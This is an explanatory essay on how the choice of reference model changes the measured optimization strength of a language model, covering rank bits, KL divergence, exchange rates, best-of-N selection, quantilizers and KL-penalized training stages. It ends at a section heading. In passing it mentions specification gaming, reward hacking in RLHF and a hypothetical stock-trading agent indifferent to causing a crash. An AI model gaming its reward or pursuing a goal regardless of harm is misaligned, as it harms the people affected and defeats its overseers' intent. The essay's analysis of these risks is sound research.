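# How the choice of reference model changes the measured optimization strength of a language model

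## Training stages, reference models and measures of optimization strength

The optimization strength of a language model is the degree to which its outputs score better than would be expected without the optimization. Measuring it requires a second model, the reference, to supply that expectation, and the result depends heavily on which reference the researcher picks. In an invented example, a grader scores a fully trained model's typical answer to some set of problems. Among samples from the raw model before any tuning, 1 in 1,024 scores at least as well. The fraction is 1 in 4 for a version that had learned to follow instructions, and 1 in 2 for a copy saved earlier in the last phase of training. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, so the same answers show 10 bits of optimization relative to the raw model, 2 relative to the instruction-following version and 1 relative to the earlier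 copy. All three values are valid because each gives the rarity of the same answers in a different population.

Much of the interest in such numbers comes from wanting to know what sort of agent training produces. A maximizer picks the option it ranks highest among those open to it, while a satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper on the distinction, describes two shoppers who both stop at a good enough price. The first stops because further searching isn't worth the time, so this shopper is still maximizing once the search itself is taken into account. The second is a genuine satisficer, who would stop there even with no other use for the time saved.

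Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution over actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition. The quantilizer ranks actions by the explicit goal, discards everything below the top q of the probability, and multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q. (An action that straddles the threshold keeps only enough probability to make the total one.) A 0.1-quantilizer therefore draws from the best tenth of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it picks the best action to which that distribution gives any probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and this limit provides the safety guarantee if that distribution is trustworthy. A pretrained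 base model is one candidate for the trusted distribution.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice of Taylor's work, illustrates the worry behind the proposal with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Such arguments depend on strong optimization, because a harder search is more likely to find an option that scores well but is terrible in some respect the goal leaves out. If trained language models optimize only mildly, these arguments apply less strongly to them.

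The number of bits does not determine what kind of agent a model is, since a satisficer with a high threshold would also score many bits. A model can be 10 bits above its base model and still be well below its ceiling, the best score it could reach on the task with the abilities it has. If a checkpoint was already close to the ceiling, a model only 1 bit above it can be at the ceiling.

### The stages of training and the models they leave behind

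A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Any saved copy can serve as a reference if one can sample from it, and modern training produces many saved copies.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, textbooks, papers and code. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test such models for reasoning, uses the term base LLM (large language model) only for a model that has been pretrained and not tuned afterward. Such a model continues a prompt but may not answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model may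 add the same question about Germany and then Italy.

Many developers now add a phase called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pretraining, and with more specialized data. When choosing a reference model, the contents of that data matter more than the length of the phase, but descriptions of the data differ. *Position* describes it as unlabeled text, typically from a particular domain. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that instruction-following and question-and-answer data are increasingly common at this stage, and that including worked reasoning has become a trend.

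The best-documented case is the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens, then a shorter phase on long documents. The mid-training mix includes instructions and thinking traces to prepare the model for later stages. Olmo 3 Base is the model released after all three phases, so although it is a base model in the usual sense, it has already seen many questions followed by worked answers. It therefore likely already has some of the skill that a comparison with a base model would normally credit to tuning, and the finished model should look less optimized than it would against a base model without such a mid-training phase.

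Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains on pairs of an instruction and a target answer. The resulting SFT model has learned by imitation and not directly from a reward, but that does not make it a neutral starting point. According to Lambert, the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples, mostly synthetic and drawn from finished models such as GPT-4o. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the developers sampled answers from a checkpoint that had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning, filtered them, and fine-tuned on the roughly 800,000 they kept. An SFT model made this way imitates outputs already selected by score, so using it as the reference model leaves that selection out of the measured optimization strength.

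Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these judgments. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. The model produced by each stage can serve as a reference, and a long reinforcement-learning run also leaves a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

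"Instruct model" is the loosest of the common terms. *Position* uses "instruct LLM" for any model that has undergone post-training, whether that was only SFT or included several rounds of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, has had SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If an experimenter treats it as a plain assistant and measures another model against it, they are using a reference that developers already optimized for reward. The SFT model from two stages earlier in its training would give a different result.

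The order of the stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models read out what they represent, lists three open base models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. OLMo 2 7B goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B goes from SFT to reinforcement learning to DPO, followed by a final alignment stage. So the checkpoint before reinforcement learning is a DPO model for OLMo 2 and an SFT model for Apertus. The OLMo 3 7B base model has three separate lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. An instruct reference for RL-Zero therefore has to come from one of the other two lines.

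Lambert describes a recent recipe, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train specialist copies of a model with reinforcement learning (more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then teach a single student all their skills. If the reference model is an early checkpoint of the student, from before it learned any of these skills, the measured optimization strength would include the effects of every teacher's reinforcement learning, even if the student had little of its own.

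Outsiders who want to measure how strongly a model optimizes often have to choose a reference model from those available. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base model, and Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training.

### The reference and the anchor

Papers on reinforcement learning also speak of a "reference model" or "reference policy", and they mean something else by it. Most RLHF implementations, Lambert writes, subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a fixed model. The training problem is then to find the policy π that maximizes

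E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ anchor),

where r is the reward for output y to prompt x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. "Anchor" is a better name for the fixed model here, because it keeps the model that restrains training apart from the model that serves for measurement afterwards. A large β holds the policy close to the anchor and a small one frees it to pursue reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem with the base model as anchor and observes that at β = 0 the objective depends on expected reward alone and makes no reference to the base model. More often, by Lambert's account, the anchor is the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes it is an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

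The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π(y | x) ∝ anchor(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The policy's probability for each output is the anchor's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. As β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that have nonzero probability under the anchor, and as β grows, it approaches the anchor. The penalty restrains optimization only relative to the anchor. If the anchor is an SFT model, the formula has no term for distance from the original base model, so the final policy may be very far from that base model even when the penalty is small.

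The reference model can also change during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) starts from a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and uses a KL penalty to keep training stable. As training continues, the penalty tends to dominate the objective and the updates shrink, so the researchers periodically replace the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and restart the optimizer. Right after each replacement, the KL divergence drops to about zero, though the policy has hardly changed. The KL in the training log therefore measures divergence from the latest reference model, not how strongly the whole run has optimized the policy.

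Other groups drop the penalty altogether, arguing that models naturally diverge from their starting point when they train on long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument often applies to base models with no prior SFT, and keeps the penalty for its own, better-prepared starting model. Training without a penalty uses no reference model, so whoever measures optimization strength still has to choose one, and the training set-up doesn't indicate which.

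### The default distribution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how to measure optimization against a background distribution in *Measuring Optimization Power* in 2008, before any of these models existed. His calculation uses the optimizer's preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. He adds up the measure of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the result is about 20 bits.

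*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several proposals of this kind, rewrites the definition with an explicit default distribution, meaning one's beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Optimization power is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default and the agent gets the second best, that probability is 2/8, and the result is 2 bits. The measure uses only the ordering of outcomes, so the second best of eight scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post also tries to account for the size of these differences, but its attempts have other problems. In one, adding an invented outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low if that outcome is bad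 enough. Any rank-based measure for language models also ignores the size of differences, so an increase of several bits can correspond to a trivial gain in quality.

Yudkowsky makes clear that measured optimization depends heavily on the assumed background. He writes that people give little credit to a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding it, because they presume a base level of intelligence and measure only the improbability beyond that. Switching the reference from a base model to an instruct model has the same effect. The instruct model already responds to questions with answers, so the finished model gets no credit for doing so. Yudkowsky draws a related distinction between the optimization that Deep Blue's programmers did once, when they built the chess computer, and the optimization that Deep Blue has to do in each game. A reference from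 before training credits every answer with work that the training did once, while a late checkpoint excludes most of that work from the measurement.

A commenter on the 2023 post argued that the measure's dependence on a default distribution is a fatal or nearly fatal flaw. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a plain count of possible outcomes misses the difference. One can replace the count with a default distribution under which desert tacos are rare, but deciding how rare requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what one set out to measure. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". Another reader objected that, under this definition, an agent should become less of an optimizer as one learns how it works, since its successes stop being surprising. Someone replied that the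 surprise is conditional on no optimization process being present, whatever one believes about the agent. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the default.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to language models, because a saved model is an explicit distribution. Two people who sample from the same weights with the same prompt and sampling settings will agree, up to noise, on how often the model reaches a given score. They can still disagree about which of a short list of saved models should represent the absence of optimization. Every candidate, including a base model, is the product of an optimization process, and even a single set of weights gives different defaults depending on whether the prompt contains a few worked examples.

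A reader commenting on the 2008 post pointed out that the measure is a tail probability under the hypothesis of no optimization, much like a p-value, so it leaves out how probable the outcome would be if there were an optimizer. Suppose that any optimizer worth considering would reach at least 100 bits. Then an outcome at 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. In the opening example, 10 bits above the base model is good evidence that the finished model differs from the base model. To count it as evidence of maximizing, we would also need an estimate of what a maximizer with the same abilities would have scored.

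### Rank bits, KL divergence and exchange rate

Yudkowsky's measure carries over to language models almost word for word, with the reference in place of the default distribution. Let s be the score, for example a reward or a mark for correctness. The rank bits of an output y are

rank bits(y) = −log₂ P[s(y′) ≥ s(y)], with y′ drawn from the reference for the same prompt.

Averaging this measure over prompts and the model's outputs gives a value for the model rather than for a single output. Comparisons between reference models have to use the same score, otherwise they mix the effect of changing the reference with the effect of changing the score.

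A model compared with itself scores an average of 1 nat, the natural-log unit, or about 1.44 bits. To see why, suppose that the tested model and the reference are identical and that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur. The chance that a fresh reference sample does at least as well as a given output then varies from output to output, and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its negative natural logarithm follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same exponential variable to analyse keeping the best of several samples. The median score is exactly 1 bit, which corresponds to an answer that 1 in 2 reference samples equals or beats. The invented checkpoint figure at the start, 1 bit for a typical answer, is therefore no sign of improvement, because the checkpoint itself would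 typically score the same.

The baseline is lower when samples can tie. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, a wrong answer scores 0 bits, since every reference sample does at least as well, and a right answer scores −log₂ p, where p is the reference model's success rate. A model identical to the reference then averages −p log₂ p, which is at most about 0.53 bits. An average of 1 bit therefore means something very different on a pass-or-fail task than on a finely graded one, so it helps to report what the reference model scores against itself alongside any result.

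Large values also take many samples to measure. If 1 in 1,024 base samples reaches a given level, 10,000 draws for one prompt will include about ten that reach it, which is enough to estimate the value to within roughly half a bit. If no sample reaches the level, the draws give only a lower bound.

KL divergence needs no score. It is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over outputs of the tested policy π:

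KL(π ‖ ref) = E[log₂ π(y | x) − log₂ ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

Lambert describes the usual way to estimate the KL divergence between the tested model and the reference. The tested model generates answers, each model's log-probabilities for the tokens in an answer are added up, and the difference between the two totals is averaged over the answers. The result is exactly zero if the models are identical. Because the average is taken over the tested model's own outputs, it rises sharply when that model writes things the reference would almost never write, but hardly at all when it stops writing things the reference often writes.

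KL divergence measures any change in a model's output distribution, including changes that don't improve its outputs. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a stock phrase that the reference uses once in a thousand answers. That habit alone adds about 10 bits of KL divergence, but it adds no rank bits if the grader ignores the phrase. KL divergence also depends on how a model reaches a given score. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights takes much more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the weights. A large KL value is therefore weak evidence of strong optimization towards any particular score, while a value near zero is good evidence that little has changed relative to that reference.

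The exchange rate expresses the comparison in samples. Let a be the performance of one output from the tested model and A(N) the performance of best-of-N from the reference. Then

exchange rate = min{N ≥ 1 : A(N) ≥ a}.

Bhatnagar (2026) named the quantity in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compared an image model after reinforcement learning with its base model on 398 prompts. Matching one image from the trained model took about 7.5 base images when a perfect picker chose among them, and more than 32 with pickers usable in practice.

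For a pass-or-fail score and a perfect picker, A(N) on one prompt is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the reference succeeds 20 percent of the time and the tested model 80 percent, eight samples from the reference are enough to match the tested model. If the tested model succeeds 99 percent of the time, it takes 21. If the reference never succeeds, no number of samples is enough, and the exchange rate is infinite even if the tested model rarely succeeds. An average over prompts can combine these cases into one unremarkable number.

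The values below compare the three measures for some simple policies against a single reference. They assume continuous scores, and for the exchange rate they also assume the score is an output's percentile among reference samples.

| Tested policy | Average rank bits | KL divergence (bits) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 1.44 | 0 | 1 |
| Best of 4 reference samples | 3.01 | 0.92 | 4 |
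| Quantilizer on the top 1/4 | 3.44 | 2 | 7 |
| Best of 1,024 reference samples | 10.83 | 8.56 | 1,024 |
| Quantilizer on the top 1/1,024 | 11.44 | 10 | 2,047 |

The entries follow from short calculations. Best-of-N averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N nats of rank, at a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats and averages one nat of rank more than that, the same one nat that a model averages when measured against itself. The top-1/1,024 quantilizer is worth about twice as many samples as best-of-1,024 because, in 37 percent of cases, none of the 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024.

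On the same percentile scale, if the finished model in the opening example always answered at exactly the levels given there, its exchange rate would be 1,023 against the base model, 3 against the instruct model and 1 against the checkpoint. These ranks don't determine its KL divergence from each reference model, because they give at most a lower bound on it. One row of such a comparison also can't be derived from another by subtraction, because rank bits from successive stages need not add up.

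## How results from two references are related

A finished language model usually has at least two candidate references, such as its base model and an instruct model from partway through its training. If we add the final model's KL divergence from the instruct model to the instruct model's divergence from the base, the sum can be lower than, higher than or equal to the final model's divergence from the base, depending on whether the later training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Converting rank bits and exchange rates between references raises separate problems.

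Here, the final model is the one being tested. The instruct model can be any model between the base model and the final model, with or without preference or reinforcement training, because the algebra is the same.

### Converting a KL divergence

For a single output y to a given prompt, the log-ratio between the final model and the base splits into two parts:

log[final(y) / base(y)] = log[final(y) / instruct(y)] + log[instruct(y) / base(y)].

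Averaging both sides over the final model's outputs gives

KL(final ‖ base) = KL(final ‖ instruct) + E[log(instruct(y) / base(y))], with y drawn from the final model.

The last term is the correction for changing the reference. It averages the log-ratio of the instruct model's probability to the base model's over the final model's outputs. KL(instruct ‖ base) averages the same log-ratio over the instruct model's outputs, so it can never be negative, but the correction can. The correction is negative when the final model's outputs have a lower average log-probability under the instruct model than under the base model.

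*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this step to compare best-of-N with the policy that KL-penalized training would produce. The log-ratio has a simple form there, since the penalized policy is the base model multiplied by exp(r/β) and a constant. If the instruct model is such a policy, with reward r and penalty weight β, the conversion becomes

KL(final ‖ base) = KL(final ‖ instruct) + KL(instruct ‖ base) + (E_final[r] − E_instruct[r]) / β.

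The sum of the two stages is too low if the later training raised the earlier stage's reward further, and too high if it lowered that reward. The formula uses the reward that produced the instruct model, and the final stage may have trained on a different one.

Anyone with all three sets of weights can estimate the correction by averaging the difference between the instruct and base log-probabilities over answers from the final model. A published value of KL(instruct ‖ base) can't replace it, because that value is an average over the instruct model's answers. The conversion also fails if a term is infinite. Some sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens entirely, and if the instruct model then gives zero probability to something the final model writes, the divergence from the instruct model is infinite, even if the output is likely under the base model.

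A case with one prompt and two possible answers shows how far off the sum can be. The base model gives answer A with probability 0.5, the instruct model with probability 0.1, and the final model with probability 0.5 again. One could imagine that A is an answer with the working written out, that instruction tuning on short replies made it rare, and that later training on mathematics brought it back. The final model is identical to the base on this prompt, so its divergence from the base is 0. Its divergence from the instruct model is

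0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) ≈ 1.16 − 0.42 = 0.74 bits.

The correction is therefore −0.74 bits. The instruct model is 0.53 bits from the base, so adding the distances for the two stages would give 1.27 bits between two identical models.

The earliest reference made the model look the most optimized in the example that opened the previous section, but here the base makes it look the least optimized. The other measures give the same result if A is the correct answer. Matching one output from the final model takes one sample from the base but seven from the instruct model. If A is the wrong answer, the KL divergence from the instruct model is still 0.74 bits, even though accuracy has fallen from 90 to 50 percent.

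Averaging the divergences from the two references to avoid choosing between them introduces a third reference that nobody trained. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted average of KL divergences equals the divergence from the normalized geometric mean of the references, plus a constant that is the same for every tested model. With equal weights in the two-answer case, the geometric mean gives A with probability 0.25. The final model's average divergence is 0.37 bits, of which 0.21 is its divergence from the geometric mean and 0.16 is the constant. Even a model that matched the geometric mean exactly would have an average divergence of 0.16 bits.

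### Two rounds of selection on the same score

A commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's measure anticipated the stage-by-stage approach. The commenter suggested describing a system's optimization power through a series of simpler systems leading up to it, and measuring what each level adds against something like the previous level's outputs. This would help when a uniform count of physical states makes a trivial action look enormously powerful. The commenter also warned that if system B is roughly like choosing the best of N options from system A, and system C is roughly like choosing the best of M options from B, then C isn't necessarily much like choosing the best of N times M options from A.

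The multiplication does hold when both levels are exactly best-of-N selection on the same score. If we draw M batches of N outputs from the base, keep the best output from each batch, and then keep the best of those, the result is the best of all NM draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula behind this. If u is an output's percentile among base samples, running from 0 to 1, the chance that the best of N draws falls at or below u is u^N. The chance that the best of M such outputs falls at or below u is therefore (u^N)^M, or u^(NM).

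The KL divergences don't add in the same way. For a continuous score, best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the model it samples. Let the instruct model be best-of-16 from the base, and the final model best-of-16 from the instruct model. Each stage then measures 1.84 nats, and the two sum to 3.67. The final model is best-of-256 from the base, so the direct measurement is 4.55 nats. For any N and M the gap is

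KL(final ‖ base) − KL(instruct ‖ base) − KL(final ‖ instruct) = (1 − 1/N)(1 − 1/M),

which is 0.88 nats here.

The gap comes from the correction term. At percentile u, the log-ratio between the instruct model and the base is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, which is highest for the best outputs. This log-ratio averages 1.84 nats over the instruct model's outputs and 2.71 nats over the final model's outputs, because the final model's outputs are concentrated nearer the top.

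Each gap of this kind is less than 1 nat, but the gaps add up over a long sequence of small steps. One round of best-of-2 has a divergence of only 0.19 nats. Ten rounds make best-of-1,024, whose divergence from the starting model is 5.93 nats. Measuring each round against the one before and adding the ten results gives 1.93 nats, about a third of the total.

These values also assume that no single answer is very probable. Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound on it. They bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For best-of-256, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 13 million. Long free-form answers can meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers cannot. In their example of two equally likely answers, one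 better than the other, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

If we run the two rounds of best-of-16 on that pair of answers, the instruct model already produces the better one almost every time. It is about 0.69 nats from the base, and the final model is almost 0 nats from the instruct model. The sum of the stages is now nearly equal to the direct measurement. The second round looks like no optimization when measured from the instruct model, although it was the same best-of-16 procedure as before.

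Other forms of selection combine differently, even when every round uses the same score. The next table compares the two rounds of best-of-16 with two rounds of quantilization, each keeping the top quarter of the previous model's outputs. Scores are percentiles among base samples.

| Selection and measure | Instruct from base | Final from instruct | Final from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 twice: KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 1.84 | 4.55 |
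| Best-of-16 twice: average rank (nats) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 6.12 |
| Best-of-16 twice: exchange rate | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Top quarter twice: KL divergence (nats) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Top quarter twice: average rank (nats) | 2.39 | 2.39 | 3.77 |
| Top quarter twice: exchange rate | 7 | 7 | 31 |

For the quantilizer, the KL divergences add exactly. The first round made every output it kept four times as likely, so the correction is the same whichever of them the second round keeps. But the exchange rates don't multiply, which is the kind of failure the commenter had in mind. Two stages worth seven samples each are together worth 31 base samples, not 49.

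With ranks, the sum of the two stages exceeds the measurement from the start in both cases, because each measurement includes the one nat that a model scores against itself and the sum counts it twice. Subtracting that nat from every measurement makes the quantilizer's stages add exactly. For best-of-16, it leaves 2.38 nats per stage, or 4.76 in total, which is less than the 5.12 measured from the start.

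On a single pass-or-fail prompt, the chance that N samples include a correct answer depends only on the model's success rate, so exchange rates multiply exactly, before rounding, however the models were trained. This no longer holds when accuracy is averaged over prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds 10 percent of the time on each of two prompts. The instruct model reaches 90 percent on one and stays at 10 on the other, and the final model reaches 90 on both. Judged by average accuracy, it takes 7 base samples to match the instruct model and 16 instruct samples to match the final model. The product is 112, yet 22 base samples are enough to match the final model. The product is too large because most of the 16 instruct samples are needed for the prompt the instruct model hadn't learned, and multiplying by 7 scales them up for an improvement on the other prompt.

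### Iterated best-of-N distillation

The multiplication rule has a practical use in training. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model so that one of its samples resembles the best of N samples from the initial model. Best-of-N sampling needs N generations for every answer. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a better but more compute-intensive procedure, moves that computation into training. A large N is difficult to distill directly because small errors in the estimated percentiles have large effects, and each training example drawn from the best-of-N distribution requires N generations.

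The iterative version trains the policy towards the best-of-n distribution of an anchor model, with a small n of 2 or 4, and periodically replaces the anchor with the current policy. In theory, M rounds produce the best-of-n^M distribution of the original model, so ten rounds at n = 2 would reach best-of-1,024 without comparing 1,024 samples.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summarization, using a reward model to score the summaries. They moved the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared the results with single-stage distillation at N = 4, 8 and 16. The single-stage runs stopped improving, sooner for smaller N, while the iterative runs kept gaining reward. The two methods had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original model. This supports treating the rounds as one larger selection, although it doesn't test whether the sample counts multiply exactly.

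A later test on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, shows that real runs can depart from exact best-of-n selection. One run moved the anchor to the current policy every 50 steps, and another set it to a moving average of the policy's weights, a variant that *Faster WIND* (2024) mentions. Reward rose at the same pace in both, but the moving-average run stayed much closer to the original model in KL divergence. Exact best-of-n selection allows only one divergence for each level of reward, so at least one of the runs can't have followed it.

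### Selection on different scores

Stages of post-training often have different targets. Suppose each output has a style score and a reward score, which are independent among base-model outputs. Best-of-16 selection on style turns the base model into the instruct model, and best-of-16 selection on reward then turns the instruct model into the final model.

The KL divergences now add exactly. The divergence is 1.84 nats for each stage and 3.67 nats when measured directly from the base. Selecting on reward doesn't change how style is distributed, and the log-ratio between the instruct model and the base depends only on style, so the log-ratio has the same average over the final model's outputs as over the instruct model's. The correction therefore equals KL(instruct ‖ base).

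The final model's rank on reward is the same from either reference. Selecting on style left the instruct model with the same distribution of rewards as the base, so an output that beats 99 percent of samples from one beats 99 percent from the other. The average is 4.88 rank bits in both cases, and the exchange rate is 16. Measured by KL divergence, however, the final model is twice as far from the base as from the instruct model.

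Rank bits depend on the reference only through the fraction of its outputs to a given prompt that reach a given score. Changing the reference therefore changes the result only if the training between the two references changed the scores their outputs get. In the example that opened the previous section, the same answers measured 10 bits against the raw model and 2 bits against the instruction-following one, so instruction tuning must have shifted the grader's scores a great deal. If it had changed only features of the outputs that don't affect those scores, the two values would have been equal.

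Instruction tuning can move the score by changing its spread, even if the average stays the same. Suppose that rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 in both references, but with a standard deviation of 1 in the base model and 0.5 in the instruct model. The measured optimization strength of a final answer with reward 2 is then 5.5 bits relative to the base model and 14.9 bits relative to the instruct model. A researcher who compared only average rewards would wrongly conclude that instruction tuning had not moved the score, and would not expect the same answer to be so much rarer under the instruct model.

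Real scores are rarely independent. An answer that follows instructions clearly will often earn more reward, and sometimes two targets conflict. Suppose style and reward each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 among base outputs, with some correlation between them. KL-penalized training first raises average style by 2, which produces the instruct model, and a second stage then raises average reward by 2 above the instruct model's average. The KL divergence of each model from the one before it is 2 nats. Whatever the correlation, an answer at the final model's average reward scores 5.5 rank bits measured against the instruct model, but measurements against the base vary widely with the correlation.

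| Correlation of style and reward | KL of final from base (nats) | Rank bits of final from base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same score) | 8 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 5.5 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| −1 (exact opposites) | 0 | 1 |

The divergence from the base is 4 + 4ρ nats, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is −1, the second stage undoes the first and the final model is the base again, as in the two-answer case. Measurements against the instruct model are identical in all five rows, so they cannot distinguish the rows.

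### Repeated training with a KL penalty

The gap between the sum and the direct measurement is also larger in this table than best-of-N could produce. With a correlation of 1, the two stages sum to 4 nats and the direct divergence is 8, whereas two rounds of best-of-N can never leave a gap of more than 1 nat. The reason lies in how KL-penalized stages combine. Training with penalty weight β multiplies the anchor's probabilities by exp(r/β), up to a constant. If the result becomes the anchor for a second stage with the same reward, the factors multiply:

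final ∝ base · exp(r/β₁) · exp(r/β₂) = base · exp(r · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂)).

The inverse penalty weights add. Two stages at 0.1 give 10 + 10 = 20, which is the inverse of 0.05, so they equal a single stage from the base with weight 0.05. In general, k stages at weight β equal one at β/k. So the last stage's weight alone doesn't determine how tightly the whole process held the model to its base. If the stages have different rewards, the exponents still add, and the result matches a single stage with reward r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ and penalty weight 1.

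A formula in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) implies that, for a pass-or-fail reward, each stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If a base model succeeds 1 percent of the time and the weight β is 0.5, one stage raises success to 6.9 percent and a second raises it to 35.5 percent. A single stage with β = 0.25 would give the same final success rate.

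Best-of-N fits the same scheme, except that its reward depends on the reference model. Sessa and colleagues show that, for a continuous score, best-of-N is the solution of KL-penalized training with the log of an output's percentile as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as the penalty weight. Two stages with N = 16 therefore have inverse weights of 15 each. If both stages used percentiles among the base model's outputs, the inverse weights would add to 30 and the result would be best-of-31. But the second stage uses percentiles among the instruct model's outputs. Reaching the top tenth of those is much harder than reaching the top tenth of the base model's, so the same penalty weight selects more strongly in the second stage, and the result is best-of-256.

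One has to know which reward each stage used before combining the stages. A reward model with frozen weights gives an output the same reward in both stages, so the inverse penalty weights add. A reward that depends on beating the current model's own samples becomes harder to earn as the model improves, so adding the weights understates the total.

The formula also assumes that each stage reaches its exact solution, which real training only approximates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resetting the reference of the KL penalty during training led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. The formula cannot account for this effect, because it gives the same final policy whether or not the run is split into stages.

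Splitting training into stages also changes which solutions it can find. Shu and colleagues point out that a model trained on a fixed set of samples from its starting point can't learn answers missing from that set, however long it trains, and that covering rare correct answers takes on the order of 1/p samples when the starting success rate is p. In the example above, 16 samples include a correct answer 15 percent of the time when drawn from the base model, and 68 percent of the time when drawn from the model after one stage. In theory, the single stage at weight 0.25 reaches the same policy as the two stages at 0.5, but with 16 samples per prompt, the single stage would have no correct answer to learn from on about five prompts in six. If the starting success rate is zero, adding stages doesn't help, because each stage only multiplies that rate by a finite factor.

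## The pretrained base model as the reference

A base model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and nobody rewards it for what its outputs bring about, such as a correct proof or a working program. Comparing a finished model with its base therefore counts everything developers did afterwards to make it achieve such results. An instruct reference leaves out any preference training or reinforcement learning that the instruct model went through. This is the main argument for measuring optimization strength from the base.

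Pretraining uses a prediction objective, but people wrote much of the text to achieve something, and a model that imitates it well picks up some of their skill. A model that has learned to continue the game records of strong chess players should play better than chance, though nobody rewarded it for winning. The base model already has that skill, so comparing the finished model with the base doesn't count it. Even if the distance from the base includes all the outcome-directed training, it can also include other changes, such as a new answer format or a habit of opening with a particular word.

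### The base model as a quantilizer's trusted distribution

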